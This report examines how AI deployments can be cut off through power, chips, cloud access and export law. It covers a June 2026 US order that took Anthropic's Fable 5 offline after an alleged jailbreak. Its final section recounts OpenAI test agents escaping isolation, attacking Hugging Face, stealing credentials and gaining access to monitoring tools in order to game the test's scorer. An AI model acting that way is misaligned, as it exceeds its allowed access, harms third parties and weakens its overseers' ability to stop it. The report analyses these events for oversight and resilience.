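# How AI deployments can be cut off: hosting, power, chips and software updates as points of control

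## What an AI deployment needs in order to keep running

An AI deployment is an AI system in use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a program that sorts satellite images for an army. The trained model behind it is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable computers, powers and cools them, and connects them to users. The organisation that runs a deployment, its operator, rarely provides all of this itself. It may get the model from one company, the computers from another and the electricity from a utility, and any of these suppliers might cut it off.

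An operator may need to cut off an AI system that is misbehaving, or a government may want to deny AI to an enemy. For those who depend on the system, the possibility of being cut off is a weakness. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* uses the term "AI coercion" for the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation, and argues that most governments have not yet treated their dependence as a strategic threat.

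### One request, from the device to the weights and back

When an office worker types a question into a chatbot, her computer sends the text over the office network and her internet provider's lines, and perhaps through an undersea cable, to a data centre. Before the question reaches a model, a server there checks that the account exists, has been paid for and is within its limits. Software on a customer's own machines often makes a similar check, contacting the vendor's server from time to time to confirm that the licence is still valid.

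If the check succeeds, the question goes to a server that holds accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models (Nvidia's GPUs are the best known). The weights are already in the accelerators' memory. The chips turn the question into numbers, combine those numbers with the weights, and produce the answer one fragment of a word at a time, running the model again for each fragment. Engineers call this step inference. The answer then travels back over the network to the worker's screen.

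All of this depends on electricity and cooling. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the demand of large AI data centres at tens to hundreds of megawatts per site. He also estimates that a rack of servers needs liquid cooling once it draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which is now common. Chips that lose their cooling slow down and then switch off to avoid damage. Better software can get more work out of the available power, but it cannot remove the need for it.

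### Halting a system and freezing it

The deployment uses some of these supplies every second, or at least at every request, and it halts if one of them is cut off. The operator needs the other supplies only to repair, improve or enlarge the system. Losing one of those freezes the deployment, meaning that it keeps answering questions but the operator can no longer make such changes.

| Supply | When the deployment uses it | Effect of a cut | What can delay or soften the effect |
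|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Every second | Halt | Batteries, generators and their fuel |
| Cooling | Every second | Halt | Spare pumps, a lighter workload |
| Network link | Every request from outside | Halt for distant users | A second line, a satellite link |
| Login or licence check | Each session, or at intervals | Halt | An earlier approval stored on the machine |
| Inference on somebody else's servers | Every request | Halt | Another provider's model |
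| Accelerators and spare parts | When parts fail or demand grows | Freeze | A stock of spares |
| Software updates | At intervals | Freeze | Isolation from the internet, in-house repairs |
| New model versions | When the developer releases one | Freeze | Models that anyone may download |

An AI system that loses an essential supply will stop doing its job, but the time this takes can vary greatly from one supply to another. A blocked login takes effect at the next request. Software that checks its licence once a month may keep working for weeks.

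A freeze can also slowly turn into a halt, because parts wear out and a security hole that nobody can patch may force the operator to switch the system off. Long before that, the system falls behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles roughly every nine months. An operator that cannot buy chips gets none of that growth, but it can still get more out of the chips it has as long as new methods or new models reach it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

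### Who makes the cut

The simplest case is an operator that stops its own system. The operator has the passwords and normally the legal right, and it needs nobody's cooperation.

A supplier can also cut off a customer, because terms of service usually let a cloud company or model developer suspend an account. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls such decisions a form of private governance and thinks they are most dangerous when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its reasoning is opaque and the customer has no effective appeal. A supplier can also stop service without intending to. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the leading developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings and that some could go out of business, although they think a buyer would probably take over.

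A government can compel either the operator or the supplier to cut off a deployment. The customer may see what looks like an ordinary outage, but the supplier cannot repair it. Cruzes distinguishes legal control, which depends on jurisdiction and ownership, from operational control, which is the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A ministry may have legal control without operational control, in which case its order works only if it can reach a company whose staff can carry it out.

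A physical attack requires neither jurisdiction nor anyone's consent. An accident in 2008 suggests what one could do to a network. A ship's anchor severed two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Farrell and Newman (2019) use the episode in *Weaponized Interdependence* to show how few routes internet traffic has. They cite figures from 2013, when roughly 300 cables carried 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic.

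How much a cut matters depends on who can make it, how soon the system stops, how selective the cut is, and what can replace the lost supply. Selectivity depends mostly on where the cut is made. A login server handles accounts individually, so a supplier can refuse one customer and still serve others, but only on grounds it can check. When a US order of June 2026 barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Cutting the power to a data centre is less selective because it shuts down the whole building, affecting every customer.

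### Chokepoints

Most of the literature on replacement starts from Farrell and Newman. They treat the world economy as a set of networks, in which nodes such as banks or internet exchanges have ties to other nodes. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, without intending to use them as weapons. But a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit or penalise other parties' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

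One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank shut out of it had few good ways to arrange payments abroad. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the general condition as one in which an "actor" exploits its position in a network for bargaining advantage, which can include companies as well as states.

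In Farrell and Newman's account, a state can use a chokepoint only if a network has one hub or a few that users find extremely difficult to go round. The state must also have physical or legal jurisdiction over those hubs, and domestic institutions that let it use them. A large market share is therefore not enough. Oil does not meet the conditions, because the market has too many sellers for any single point of control. The internet met only some of them in 2019, because American companies ran many of the hubs but the US government lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries out. Woodward and Rogoyski read the June 2026 order as the closing of a chokepoint, which would mean that this legal gap no longer exists for some AI models.

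For a deployment, the condition that does most of the work is the difficulty of going round the hub, and in practice this is a matter of time. A supplier has leverage for as long as the operator needs to find a substitute, install it and trust it. (Farrell and Newman set their theory apart from an older one about pairs of countries, in which one depends on the other and lacks a second supplier. AI deployments can be exposed in both ways.)

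Some supplies take much longer to replace than others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network like SWIFT. This should make models easier to replace, because a company can switch chatbots on its own, while a bank gains little by leaving SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too. The company still has to rework whatever it built around the old chatbot. Marciniak lists data, workflows, security processes and staff skills among the things a customer adapts to a single provider. According to Cruzes, an operator that loses a building can move inference to another site more easily than training, because training ties thousands of accelerators together within strict limits on delay.

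Chips are among the slowest inputs to replace, since additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). States sometimes accept the delay and cost of building their own supply because they do not trust the supplier's assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS led Europe and China to build their own systems and Russia to revive an old one, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars.

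### Where the computing and the models are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

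Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It counts chips by owner, not location, and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by then, about a third of all the country's AI computing. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing CNAS, put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing used to develop and run the most advanced systems at about 90 per cent.

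Models follow the same pattern, though China is closer behind the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. OpenAI alone accounted for 19. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so these figures show the general pattern but are not a complete count.

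These figures probably overstate how many independent substitutes exist. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, so a customer who switches developers may still depend on the same few cloud companies. A backup is useful only if it does not depend on the supply that has failed. Marciniak notes more generally that models that appear to compete can share a cloud provider or a chip supplier.

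The United States also depends on a foreign supplier. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, though it began some production in the United States in 2025. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds chokepoints throughout the layers of AI, from minerals and energy to models and skilled people, and concludes that almost no country could run the whole stack alone. Brookings, which published the report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are among its donors. The conclusion suits those companies, but the figures on chips and computing also support it.

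### Four common arrangements

Users reach a hosted model over a network, while its weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. The most common form of release in 2025 was access through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models as released this way. The customer has an account and its own data, but other parties own everything else that each request needs.

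An organisation can rent servers and storage from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon and build its own system on them. Customers that bring their own model weights can move to another provider if they have kept a copy and can find enough accelerators elsewhere. Others use a developer's model through the cloud company's service, so either the developer or the cloud company can cut them off.

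Armed forces and intelligence agencies often keep classified work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet. A model used there runs from a copy of the weights on servers inside the network, and logins are also checked inside it, so the developer cannot switch the model off remotely. Staff bring in the developer's new versions and repairs by a controlled route. If the developer withdrew, the system would stop receiving these updates but would keep running unless the operator agreed to a request to shut it down.

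The remaining arrangement is an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, on hardware that the operator owns. The weights may be free, but the operator has to buy enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An accelerator has at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to spread the model over many accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic servers for a country's government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise keeping a copy of lawfully obtained weights, because a government could restrict the sites that distribute them. An operator with its own copy still needs constant electricity and cooling, and will eventually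 need new chips.

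## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government caused the American company Anthropic to switch off its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching them. The government used export controls, the laws that govern which goods and technologies may go abroad and who may receive them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, no earlier US measure had restricted foreign access to advanced American models so broadly. The general-purpose model came back after about eighteen days, and lawyers still disagree about whether the order was lawful.

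### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations use it to find weaknesses in important systems before attackers do.

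A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit powerful models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could get round those safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes about 24 hours in which senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person at Anthropic gave a different picture of the Friday to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On this account the government phoned at 1 pm Washington time, gave the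 company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. (HSF Kramer attaches the 90 minutes to the written order, but on the Axios account the deadline came by phone, more than four hours before any letter.)

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the company had to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

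AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced at 9:26 pm that it was revoking access, according to a copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, roughly four and a half hours after the letter and nine hours after the phone call.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers organisations incorporated abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa was also a foreign person, as were any Anthropic employees without citizenship or permanent residence.

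An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from, and a payment card shows who pays for it, but neither shows the user's citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one subscription may serve hundreds of employees whom the developer has never dealt with individually. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to build a citizenship check. Because any answer to a foreign user might have broken the law, it refused everyone. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, calls this probably the only way to comply, though he was otherwise critical of the order.

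Many customers did not get the model from Anthropic directly. AWS offered Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, which keeps customers' data within AWS (AWS, 2026). Bedrock customers lost the model the same evening, because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Reuters, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service also had to restore the model later. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that GitHub's coding assistant lost it too, and that sessions already running began to fail. A customer with accounts at three cloud companies still depended on Anthropic for the model, and the letter bound Anthropic.

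Anthropic's other models stayed online because Lutnick had named only two. AWS told customers they could keep using Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. A company that had moved to Fable 5 that week could send the same requests to Opus 4.8 and get somewhat weaker answers, so for most customers the order was closer to a forced downgrade than a shutdown. Mythos 5's users lost more. They were using it to find software flaws, and Anthropic considers it better at this than any other model, so an older Claude was a poor replacement.

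American competitors were not a fully independent fallback either. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that by late June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied without receiving a comparable order, though it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

### The alleged jailbreak

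A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic accepts that Amazon researchers found one in Fable 5 and that the government learned of their report. The dispute is about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) cites a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

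Amazon, which has also invested in Anthropic, has said less. Its spokesperson said only that governments quite often consult the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

Anthropic first responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. By 30 June, it had studied Amazon's report and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model it tested could reproduce that demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

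Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, but its account has some outside support. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The administration has relied on assertions from officials, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical finding that outsiders could check. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is better supported than the administration's. The company may still have handled the warning badly, since both sides agree that officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and that it did not.

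### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. Its co-founder Tom Brown later joined talks with Lutnick. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a report in Fortune (2026).

The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*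 (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to restore it on other companies' clouds as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock on 1 July.

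Anthropic got this result with one technical change, a new classifier. This smaller AI system checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests, which Fable 5 then passes to Opus 4.8.

The company also promised to give government partners earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this continues work that Anthropic was already doing. No published agreement shows which promises Commerce required, though Lutnick cited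 a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" when he eased the order on 26 June. The executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to cooperate before release, but after two weeks without its best products, Anthropic had committed to do so.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The order was lawful only if export law covered the models, Commerce could restrict them by private letter, and letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counted as an export.

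**Models as controlled items.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to control commodities, software and technology, which it does through the Export Administration Regulations. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick never identified an item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. If Commerce meant to control the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time.

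The Biden administration's Commerce Department had tried to control model weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The rule did not cover open-weight models, and an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export weights to most destinations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, saying it would have stifled innovation. When officials wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, they therefore had no working rule on models and had to use more general powers.

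Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the regulations might not have applied to Anthropic at all, because they exempt widely disseminated software. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument that Fable 5's users never receive the software.

The US Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally needed for a new regulation. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia received one in 2025.

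Lutnick relied on a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision obviously supports a ban that also covers civilians in countries such as Canada. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* accepts that is-informed letters are an established tool but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, and Mayer Brown reaches the same view. A defender of the order could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from any country, so a ban limited to China would not stop them. But the officer could also use an American's account, which the order on its face did not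 restrict.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure behind the order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Lutnick whether his department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models still in unrestricted public use had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

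The government's case is weakest on whether remote use counts as an export. Under the regulations, exports include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

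Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

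Commerce's best reply is that access might amount to a slow export if a foreigner can use a model's answers to rebuild part of it. This is done by distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the human-readable source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports.

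Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, is often contrasted with these critics because he called the legal authority plausible. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its contents. He distinguishes the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. An answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be "technology" under the Act. A ban on all foreign access would then also depend on the claim that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name and never mentioned particular answers.

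Rozenshtein also finds it "far from clear" that remote access counts as an export, so his view differs less from the Harvard essay's than the headlines suggest. Commerce had stronger authority over the model weights, which customers never had, than over the service they lost.

### Reactions abroad

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof of the dependence on US technology they had been warning about. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that the shutdown further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The order strengthened the case for a package of laws on chips, AI and cloud computing that the Commission had proposed earlier the same month.

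The order alarmed French politicians from the far right to the far left. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, said a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella of the National Rally urged support for Mistral, the leading French developer, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models and could expect to gain from the alarm.

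In their open letter, the security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly in future. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders, while everyone, including attackers, could still use Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind the American ones.

### Was it a switch aimed at Europe?

Christakis shares much of this criticism. He points out that the order was based on nationality, not on the danger people posed, so it denied the models to a French hospital's security team but did not cover an American criminal. But he rejects the claim by the French MP Philippe Latombe and others that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe.

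His argument starts from officials' first request, that Anthropic voluntarily withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately, and he can find none except export control, which applies to foreigners. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing companies to produce things. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. On this reading, the government wanted the models offline for everyone and used the only quick legal tool it had.

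The events of 12 June fit this explanation well. Anthropic's source and the administration's officials both describe demands to take the models down altogether, and users in Ohio lost Fable 5 at the same time as users in Lyon. The US government would be unlikely to ask Anthropic to withdraw the models at home if its aim were to deprive Europe of them.

The second half of the episode fits Christakis's account less well. When Commerce let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it approved American organisations and left out foreign ones. Allied defenders went without the model for at least four more days after their American counterparts got it back. Most Americans had no access either, and officials may have started with the organisations they knew best. But for those days the measure restored a capability to selected Americans and withheld it from allies, which Christakis says the original shutdown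 did not do.

His case also depends on Anthropic being unable to tell Americans apart from foreigners, which is why the shutdown hit Americans too. That may change. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. If it does collect this data, a future order with the same wording could cut off everyone except Americans, whatever the officials who signed it intended.

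### The legal basis and allied access since June

Lifting the order restored the service but did not settle whether the order was legal. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the controls in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there may be little left for a court to set aside.

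Commerce has not had to abandon its interpretation of the law, and Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to any company whose AI products foreigners use online, especially tools that look for software flaws. As a more orderly alternative, the firm suggests that Commerce publish technical thresholds in the control list category it keeps for newly restricted items. Developers would then at least know in advance which models were at risk. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as long as the law protected developers from arbitrary decisions.

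Allies regained Fable 5 on 1 July along with everyone else, but their access to Mythos 5 was less clear. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. The next day it reported that access to both models had returned, but did not say whether this included the partners abroad. Commerce no longer required a licence by then, so any remaining delay depended on Anthropic's willingness to consult the government.

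Two months later, Woodward and Rogoyski still described access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. They note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the models went offline. They recommend, among other things, that these countries negotiate guarantees of access with Washington in advance.

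## OpenAI stopping its own agents in 2026

A few weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on a government's orders, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began stopping some of its own AI systems on its own initiative, after finding that they had broken into another company. OpenAI began to act more than eight days after the break-in started, and by then the victim had already ended it. An operator should be able to act faster than anyone else, because it controls the servers and employs the people who run them.

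### The July intrusion

The systems were agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test with some safeguards off. The test environment was meant to be isolated from the internet.

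The agents' isolation failed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

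The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the incident report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Event | Date and time | Time since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to an agent | 11 July, 04:38 | |
| Agents first run their own commands on such a server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | About 2 days |
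| Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 16 July | About 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test | 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI's staff report the research model's family shut down | 23 July | About 12 days |
| OpenAI finds and stops one more version of it | 29 July | About 18 days |

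Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, so it could not ask the operator to stop the agents. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and it did not reveal the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion either. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. OpenAI publicly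 took responsibility on 21 July.

METR worked on OpenAI's premises for six days but agreed not to assess the company's detection or response, so the times of OpenAI's alert and shutdown come only from its own account. METR saw in the transcripts that agents were losing access, which independently supports the date Hugging Face locked them out.

### Why OpenAI could stop them

An agent needs its model for every step. Software sends the model the task and the results so far, the model produces the next command, and the software runs it. In July, some of the agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's servers and on a rented cloud machine that the agents had taken over. The model that produced them ran on servers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop the agents without access to any of the machines they had entered.

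The agents had also left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping inference would not have removed the program, but the agents could no longer have sent it new commands.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, and by early that day the eleven most important coordinators METR had identified were all gone. METR thinks an outside process killed the agents, since they had not been discussing a shared budget limit, but it does not know what the process was. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

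The attack continued, however. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected more credentials that afternoon and downloaded Hugging Face's private source code shortly after midnight. They could do this because the message board still held tools and credentials that the stopped agents had posted. Stopping some of the agents slowed the attack, but to end an attack like this, an operator has to stop every agent with access to the shared material.

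The agents were good at replacing other things they lost. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July when it rebuilt the internal service that hosted it. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the new service coming online, and had set up another board later the same day. But they had no substitute for OpenAI's inference. OpenAI's report describes no case in which agents copied a model's weights to an outside machine, which could have let them keep running after the shutdown.

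These agents also do not seem to have tried to stay running. OpenAI found little evidence that they sought to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the independent investigators, likewise wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But by 19 July, agents had credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool and administrator control over part of its research infrastructure. Agents with that access and a reason to avoid shutdown might have been considerably harder to stop.

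### Detection time and stopping time

OpenAI's alert came 199 hours and 25 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Detection therefore took about 97 per cent of the time before OpenAI acted. Staff spent most of the remaining time investigating, because they had to find out what the alert meant before they knew which runs to stop.

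OpenAI does not say when the last run ended, but it had blocked all new launches of the test by the end of 20 July, at most about 30 hours after it began the shutdown. Shutting down the whole model family took longer. Staff reported this done by 23 July, but OpenAI gives 25 July as the date it stopped all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a little-used checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Counting that checkpoint, the shutdown took about ten days from the alert, slightly longer than detection had taken. Finding every copy was the difficult part, since a known copy can be shut down quickly.

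Stopping the agents sooner after the alert would have helped OpenAI, but not Hugging Face, which had locked them out six days earlier. While OpenAI staff investigated on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of an underlying server.

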